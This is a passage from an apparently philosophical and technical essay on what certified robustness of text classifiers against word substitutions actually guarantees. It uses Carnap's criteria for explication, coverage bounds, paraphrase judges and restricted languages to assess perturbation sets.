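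Their wording is less consistent about what the substitutions preserve. The abstract calls them "label-preserving" without qualification. The introduction says that a similar word "ought not to change the label", and the formal definition says only that the altered text is "likely" to keep it. The formal definition best fits the evidence from human readers, but someone who reads only the abstract will take the premise as fact.

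The paper also uses "perturbations" as shorthand for combinations of permitted swaps. It reports that the best film-review classifier is "guaranteed to be correct on all perturbations" of most of the test reviews. Such shorthand is normal in technical writing, but the sentence could easily mislead if someone quoted it without the definition.

A perturbation set is less likely to be misunderstood if its name describes how researchers built it than if the name is borrowed from the everyday notion. Readers are unlikely to mistake the Levenshtein distance in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* for a measure of meaning, because it counts edits. But the word "synonyms" in *SAFER* may lead readers to assume that the permitted swaps keep the meaning.

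A result seems more likely to be overstated when other people repeat it. For example, *LFQA-HP-1M* assumed that TextFooler's replacements keep the meaning. TextFooler is an attack, not a certificate, but a summary of a certificate could overstate the result in the same way.

### Who weighs the criteria

People who understand what a certificate covers may still disagree about whether its perturbation set is good enough, and Carnap doesn't settle such disagreements. Österblom quotes Erik Olsson's observation that Carnap gave no rule for weighing the criteria, beyond ranking simplicity last. Olsson proposes that the explication's purpose should guide the weights. For example, a programmer building an AI system may need a very exact explicatum of knowledge, while a less exact one may be enough elsewhere if it is fruitful.

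Other philosophers give fruitfulness a fixed priority. Jonah Schupbach reads Carnap as wanting the explicatum to be as similar to the explicandum as fruitfulness allows. Mark Pinder describes a procedure in which candidates must first do well enough on all four criteria, and the most fruitful of those that qualify is then chosen. If fruitfulness means the number of theorems, word lists do better than stored paraphrases on Schupbach's reading. Under Pinder's procedure, the lists would first have to be similar enough to the everyday notion, and whether they are is the point in dispute.

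Österblom thinks some of these interpretations conflate two purposes, which he separates by adapting a distinction from Justus. The immediate purpose of an explication is to obtain a concept that is similar and useful enough to replace the old one. The ultimate purpose is whatever people want to achieve with the new concept, which for Carnap was scientific knowledge. Exactness and fruitfulness are only means to that end. In certification, the immediate purpose is to define a set that researchers can prove things about. The ultimate purpose may be to assure people that their choice of words won't affect how a program treats them, and a developer can define such a set without achieving this.

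The repair classifier could be certified against either of two perturbation sets. Set A uses fixed word lists. Set B contains 20 paraphrases of each of 500 past requests. Tenants wrote the paraphrases, and other readers checked them.

The developer may prefer A because its rules apply to every future request and the proofs are quick. Running the classifier on all 10,000 paraphrases in B would show how it handles those paraphrases, but not how it would handle request 501. The tenant has little reason to care whether the set has a simple formula, and she may prefer B because it can include "the boiler's packed in" as a version of "the heating has failed", which single-word swaps cannot produce.

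A regulator comparing several suppliers needs a test that they can't prepare for too easily. If the regulator publishes B, the suppliers can train their classifiers on those 10,000 texts, which is a reason to prefer A. If B stays secret, the regulator might rank it first, but then outsiders can't check what the results cover.

Some of this disagreement doesn't need settling, since one explicandum can have several explicata. The landlord could report both results, each with a description of its perturbation set.

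If a single certificate decides whether the landlord may use the system, a choice is unavoidable, and it should depend mainly on what the certificate has to justify. If the certificate is meant to assure tenants that their wording won't affect their place in the queue, the set must be similar to the rewordings that tenants produce, and quick proofs can't make up for a set that isn't. The tenant's objection to the lists matters much less if the certificate is meant to show that a new version of the classifier resists word swaps better than the old one.

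Evidence could also change the rankings. Suppose certificates based on A predicted which requests keep their labels when tenants rewrite them, and did so better than the classifier's confidence alone. The developer would then have an argument the tenant should take seriously. Otherwise, the number of proofs would be a poor reason to prefer A.

The parties may still disagree about how to weigh the classifier's errors. Wrongly labelling a request as routine could leave a family without heating, while wrongly labelling one as urgent may only waste a visit. Carnap's criteria don't determine how many wasted visits are worth accepting to keep one family from going without heating. That is a policy question, and the tenants have a stronger claim to be consulted on it than on the choice between two methods of proof.

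## What an adequate explication of meaning-preserving rewording would need

The landlord's certificate left the tenant's question open because nobody had established how the word lists relate to the ways she might have written her request. An adequate perturbation set would come with evidence about that relation. No published work appears to set out everything such a set would need, so the five requirements below are a proposal, inferred from Carnap's criteria and from the faults of existing sets:

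1. The definition relates four things: a text, a rewording, a context and a purpose.
2. A fixed rule decides membership, and anyone who applies the rule gets the same answer.
3. Researchers measure over-inclusion and coverage on the kind of text the certificate is for, and report how far the people judging the rewordings agreed.
4. The definition limits the total change to a text as well as each separate change.
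5. The set has a form that lets a verifier prove claims about all of it.

The definition should include context and purpose because readers' judgments of whether two wordings mean the same thing depend on both. Pinneri and Louizos wrote one of their lists to contain only replies that decline to answer. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" both decline, and a guard model should rate both as safe. But a user who had asked about sleeping pills would learn only from the second reply that the program treated the question as unsafe. The two replies are therefore equivalent for testing the guard model but not for informing the user.

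A repeatable rule lets one laboratory check another's certificate. If a language model applies the rule, the rule must include the exact instruction given to the model. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) used several wordings to ask Llama 3 8B about pairs of sentences. The model missed 9 per cent of 167 genuine paraphrases from a linguistic annotation manual when asked whether the sentences were "paraphrases", and 35 per cent when asked whether they were "semantically equivalent". With the second wording, it also wrongly accepted fewer pairs that were not paraphrases, an average of 1 per cent instead of 9. The model is small and old, but a stronger one would still need to be told which notion to apply.

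Over-inclusion has to be measured on a sample from the set, and coverage on a sample of what people actually write. Agreement between judges shows how far to trust either figure. When a semantics expert and a student independently labelled 338 pairs of very similar sentences for Michail and colleagues, they disagreed on 56, or about one in six. Their kappa was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For pairs this similar, a measured over-inclusion of 10 per cent could be due as much to the choice of judges as to the set.

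Limiting the total change keeps small changes from adding up. A simple version permits at most three swaps per text. If each swap independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the meaning, three together have an 86 per cent chance. The limit also makes proofs easier. For a text in which 103 words have one alternative each, it reduces the set from about 10^31 texts to

1 + 103 + 5,253 + 176,851 = 182,208.

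A computer can run a small classifier on all of these, which gives an exact proof without the slack of interval bounds. The proof does not cover the many legitimate rewordings that change more than three words.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) set out requirements for a related task, deciding whether two answers from a language model agree. They want the comparison to ignore differences of form, depend on the question, and need one model run per answer instead of one per pair. Certification requires more, because a proof has to cover texts that nobody has written yet.

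### What coverage adds to a certificate

If we measure coverage, we can use a certificate to draw a conclusion about real rewordings. Let X be a text from the source the certificate is meant for, and let X′ be a rewording of X drawn from real use. X is certified if the classifier labels it correctly and a proof shows that the label is constant on P(X). Let δ be the average probability that X′ falls outside P(X).

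If X is certified, X′ lies in P(X) and both texts have the same correct label, then the classifier labels X′ correctly. Therefore:

accuracy on rewordings ≥ Pr[X is certified and X′ is in P(X)] ≥ certified accuracy − δ.

The last step allows for the worst case, in which every rewording outside the set belongs to a certified text. Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 74.2 per cent on film reviews. With that accuracy and a δ of 0.1, accuracy on rewordings would be at least 64.2 per cent.

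If δ is 0.742 or more, the bound is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. Word lists probably have a δ this large for free paraphrase, because they omit every rewording that is longer or shorter than the original.

The bound also gives one way to weigh similarity against fruitfulness. Adding texts to P(x) can reduce δ, but it can also reduce certified accuracy. Suppose one set of word lists has a certified accuracy of 74 per cent and a δ of 0.6, while a wider set has 50 per cent and 0.2. The guarantee is 14 per cent for the first set and 30 per cent for the wider one, so the wider set is better for this purpose although it yields fewer certificates.

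Researchers can estimate δ from a sample. If δ were 1 per cent, the chance that 300 independent rewordings would all fall inside the set would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If all 300 do fall inside, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that δ is below about 1 per cent. If 30 of them fall outside, the corresponding upper limit is about 13 per cent, and the guarantee in the film-review example drops to about 61 per cent. (Certified accuracy has a sampling error of its own, which would lower the figure further.)

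These conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- The sampled rewordings represent real use. This matters most, and it fails if someone deliberately looks for wordings outside the set.
- Each rewording keeps the meaning, and with it the correct label. If a share η has a different correct label, the guarantee falls to certified accuracy − δ − η.
- The rewordings are independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 texts could be worth little more than 30 observations, which would only show that δ is below about 10 per cent.
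- The researchers fixed P(x) before they saw the sample. If they widen the set to take in rewordings that it missed, they need a new sample.
- The original texts come from the same source as those used to measure certified accuracy.

For a single classifier, running it on 300 real rewordings is usually better than using them to measure δ, because this estimates accuracy directly instead of giving a worst-case limit. But δ depends only on the perturbation set and the people doing the rewording, so one measurement serves for every classifier certified on that set. Measuring δ also helps a regulator who worries that suppliers will train on a published test, because training on the sample cannot change δ. The bound still holds as long as the regulator measures certified accuracy on fresh texts.

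Casadio and colleagues reported the share of unseen sentences that fall inside verified regions, which comes close to measuring the middle term of the bound directly. That share would be a lower limit on accuracy if people had written the sentences and every sentence had the intended label.

### Entailment in both directions

Logic suggests a membership rule that doesn't depend on word lists. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, needed one in order to measure how unsure a language model is. Their method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Two answers s and s′ count as having the same meaning in a context c if each follows from the other:

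c with s entails c with s′, and c with s′ entails c with s.

The context is the question, so "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?", though it entails nothing on its own. A trained classifier decides whether each entailment holds. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found the rule 92.7 per cent accurate on one collection of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

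The rule resembles Carnap's L-equivalence but uses a trained model instead of state-descriptions. Unlike intensional isomorphism, it allows sentences to differ in structure, so "Ann sold Ben a ticket" and "Ben bought a ticket from Ann" can pass. It includes a context but no purpose, so it would accept "he croaked" for "he died" even if the classifier is meant to detect disrespect.

Kuhn and colleagues also treat the relation as transitive, so they compare each new answer with only one member of each group. A model's verdicts may not be transitive. Suppose it accepts the pair A and B and the pair B and C, but rejects the pair A and C. A group that starts with B will contain all three, while a group that starts with A will leave out C. A perturbation set can avoid this dependence on order by comparing every rewording with the original text.

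Later tests suggest that entailment models both miss valid rewordings and accept invalid ones. Hoche and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. This score is not an error rate, and the paper proposes a rival method, but scores this low suggest that a set built with these models would omit many valid rewordings. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares answers across prompts and models, reports an audit of 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged, in which 8 per cent were clearly wrong.

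*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared whole groupings with those made by a human rater. The two-way rule matched the rater's grouping on 80 to 89 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and the questions.

Hoche and colleagues prefer to train an encoder, a model that produces embeddings, on answers paired with their question. The training examples label two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Substituting this encoder into existing uncertainty measures improved them in 120 of 126 settings. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. That is reasonable for questions about capital cities but not for "Name a prime number", where "two" and "three" are both correct but differ in meaning.

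Certification would also be difficult, because a verifier would have to show that the text classifier gives the same label to every text the entailment model accepts, which means reasoning about two networks at once. The set would include any strange text that the entailment model wrongly accepts, and the certificate would have to cover it. The entailment model's error rate on ordinary sentences gives little idea of how many such texts there are.

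### How well current models judge paraphrase

Large language models now often outperform small entailment models. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) compared the two on sentences from a study of why speakers choose one wording over another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) had people check automatically approved rewordings of test questions. *Peerify* (2026) had to determine whether two claims about a scientific paper express the same proposition, and *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) used a model to screen test items for semantic consistency.

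| Source | Judge | Items checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Surprisal Minimisation* | Entailment model | 400 | 85% |
| *Surprisal Minimisation* | GPT-4 | the same 400 | 98% |
| *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* | Automatic pipeline | 1,072 | 96.9–98.0% |
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | Several model judges and an entailment filter | about 1,250 | over 92% on each of four collections |
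| *Brittlebench* | Language model | 35 for each benchmark and type of change | 94% |
| *Peerify* | GPT-5-mini | 150 | 89.3% |
| *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning* | GPT-5 | 30 | 70% |

The two studies of test questions may rest on the same annotation, since both used five annotators and report the same number of pairs for each of the three collections they share. Their figures suggest low over-inclusion, around 2 to 3 per cent in the first study, but cannot show how many good rewordings the automatic check rejected, because the annotators saw only pairs it had approved. The sample for *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning* did include rejected items, 15 of the 30, and agreement was much lower. With so few items, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 85 per cent.

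When bad items are rare, a model judge can also miss them and still show high agreement with people. In *Brittlebench*, the model judge found only five failures among 2,400 altered questions. If it rejected items at the same low rate in the sample that people checked, most of the 6 per cent disagreement consists of changes that people rejected and the model accepted.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured this effect on a different task, choosing the more acceptable of two nearly identical sentences. For 5.5 per cent of the English pairs, native speakers did not support the intended answer, so a validator that approved every pair would be right 94.5 per cent of the time. Models that chose between the two sentences found 9 to 20 per cent of the bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47 per cent.

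Results also depend on the kind of sentence. Michail and colleagues tested a smaller model trained on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. The model made errors on 15 per cent of pairs of this kind, but in another collection it accepted as paraphrases 47 per cent of the pairs that people had rated as clearly different. In *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025), the best small models scored 68 to 71 per cent on PAWS pairs in Spanish, Catalan and Galician. A judge therefore needs testing on the material it will judge, with enough near misses to show whether it is too lenient.

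Models are more promising for the narrower job of identifying word senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) examined 307 items whose correct sense was in dispute. When closely related senses were grouped together, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with human reviewers at a kappa of about 0.81. Such models could reduce the mistakes in sense-specific synonym lists, but not the omissions.

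### Human-checked sets and graded similarity

A list of rewordings that people have written and checked can have very low over-inclusion, but it gives no rule for new texts. It is more useful for measuring a rule-based set.

The landlord could count how many of the tenants' checked paraphrases (set B) fall inside the set given by the word lists (set A), instead of choosing between the two sets. This would estimate δ, with the 500 past requests as the independent observations. The tenant could then see how often the certificate covers the wording that people like her use.

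Graded similarity replaces the yes-or-no rule with a score. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) recommends it because two-way entailment failed to match answers that differed only in phrasing or the order of information. The paper uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings of two answers point in the same direction.

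A score can define nested sets, one for each threshold. Researchers could then report certified accuracy and δ at several thresholds and choose the threshold with the best guarantee. This works only if the score ranks near misses below genuine rewordings, and common scores often don't. Hoche and colleagues changed the key fact in correct answers, and sentence encoders still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91.

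*Do LLMs Understand Context?* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of sentences. The sentences in one pair differ only in word order, while in the other pair the winner and loser of a contest change places. Seven standard measures gave both pairs similarly high scores, so a threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the reversal.

Their own measure breaks each text into statements of who did what to whom, then compares both the statements and the embeddings. It scored the paraphrase 1.00 and the reversal 0.48, just below the cut-off of 0.5. On short sentences, however, it did worse overall than an ordinary sentence encoder. It is also designed to ignore extra statements in one of the two texts, so it measures whether one text covers the content of the other, not whether they are equivalent.

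People and models also agree less on grades than on yes-or-no questions. In *Brittlebench*, experts and a model agreed on 94 per cent of yes-or-no judgements about meaning, but when they rated the quality of paraphrases from 1 to 5, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.447. For *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), annotators and two older models graded the consistency of lists of five answers. The models gave exactly the same grade in 66 per cent of cases and came within one point in 91 per cent. A threshold between two neighbouring grades would therefore be hard to justify from such ratings.

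### Restricted languages

Carnap could give an exact definition of L-equivalence because he worked with artificial languages. A restricted version of English with a fixed vocabulary and grammar, such as technical writers sometimes use for manuals, offers some of the same advantages.

Suppose tenants must report faults in one of two forms, "The [item] in the [room] is [fault]" or "In the [room], the [item] is [fault]". The rules state that "tap" and "faucet" are synonyms and that "broken" and "out of order" are too. Each sentence then corresponds to a record, such as item = tap, room = kitchen, fault = broken. Let r(x) be the record for sentence x. The perturbation set is

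P(x) = {x′ : r(x′) = r(x)}.

For a broken kitchen tap, the set has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. Anyone can check membership, and a computer can run the classifier on every member. Small changes cannot add up to a different meaning, because every member has the same record. If the system accepts only sentences in this language, coverage is complete and δ is zero.

The language makes the certificate easy partly because it makes the classifier less necessary. A program could turn each sentence into its record and label the record, so the wording could never affect the result. The tenant also loses the freedom that prompted her question. She can't write that the tap "has been dripping on the baby's bottles all night", even though this might make the request urgent.

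A user could write freely and have a language model translate her message into the restricted language. The proof would then cover everything after the translation, but whether two natural wordings receive the same record would depend on the translator, which would need its own test against readers' judgements. Restricted languages therefore suit forms and commands better than film reviews, where much of the meaning lies in the choice of words.

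### One explicatum or several

Several definitions could meet the five requirements for the same purpose. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) describe two ways to argue that a formal definition captures an informal idea. One, argument by derivation, is to list properties that any acceptable definition must have and prove that only one definition has them all. The five requirements can't support such an argument because they don't specify thresholds, vocabularies or limits on change.

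The other way is convergence, in which definitions with different starting points turn out to be equivalent. Computability is the standard example. In the 1930s, logicians tried to say exactly what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Turing's definition used an idealised machine, while others used a notation for functions or rules for building functions from simpler ones. Logicians then proved that all these definitions pick out the same functions.

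Feasible computation has not had the same success. A common explicatum is P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, defend P as plausible but conclude that nobody can yet show it to be the one correct choice. A rival is BPP, the class of problems that a similarly fast procedure can solve using random choices, with a limited chance of error. Nobody knows whether P and BPP are the same class, and Ladha and colleagues argue that a philosophical argument precise enough to choose between them would have to solve that mathematical problem.

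They also point out that the meaning of "feasible" depends on context. Reading the whole input counts as feasible in ordinary algorithm design, but not in property testing, which uses small samples to learn about huge objects.

P and BPP may still prove equal, but two perturbation sets cannot be equal if one permits a change that the other forbids. An edit budget, for example, permits deleting "not", while a dictionary rule may forbid it. Bordt and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They conclude that these methods cannot all formalise the same idea because their results differ so much.

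Convergence among perturbation sets would therefore have to be shown empirically. Suppose two teams define sets for repair requests, one using a dictionary and a program that identifies word senses, the other using a grammar based on tenants' own rewordings. Both apply their rules to the same 1,000 pairs of texts, half of them near misses, and each accepts 500. If they accept 480 of the same pairs, they agree on 92 per cent of the 520 pairs that at least one of them accepts. If their choices were unrelated, the expected overlap would be only 250 pairs, or 33 per cent of the 750 that at least one of them accepts.

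Such agreement would be weak evidence if both teams relied on the same embeddings or the same language model, because their sets would share its mistakes. The sets could also agree because of a shared limitation. For example, all word lists exclude rewordings that change a sentence's length, whether or not the meaning changes. Agreement would be more persuasive if readers also accepted the same pairs and if certificates based on either set ranked classifiers in the same order.

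We can reasonably expect perturbation sets to converge only if they serve the same purpose. Carnap separated two uses of "probability", degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and did not look for a single explicatum of both. A spam filter and a program that searches contracts likewise need different perturbation sets, and disagreement between those sets would not count against either.

If perturbation sets for the same purpose conflict over which repair requests are equivalent, the level of agreement among readers helps locate the fault. If readers nearly always agree about these requests, at least one of the sets is wrong. If readers disagree as often as the sets conflict, the notion of rewording needs more clarification before anyone tries to make it exact, or different groups of readers may need different explicata.
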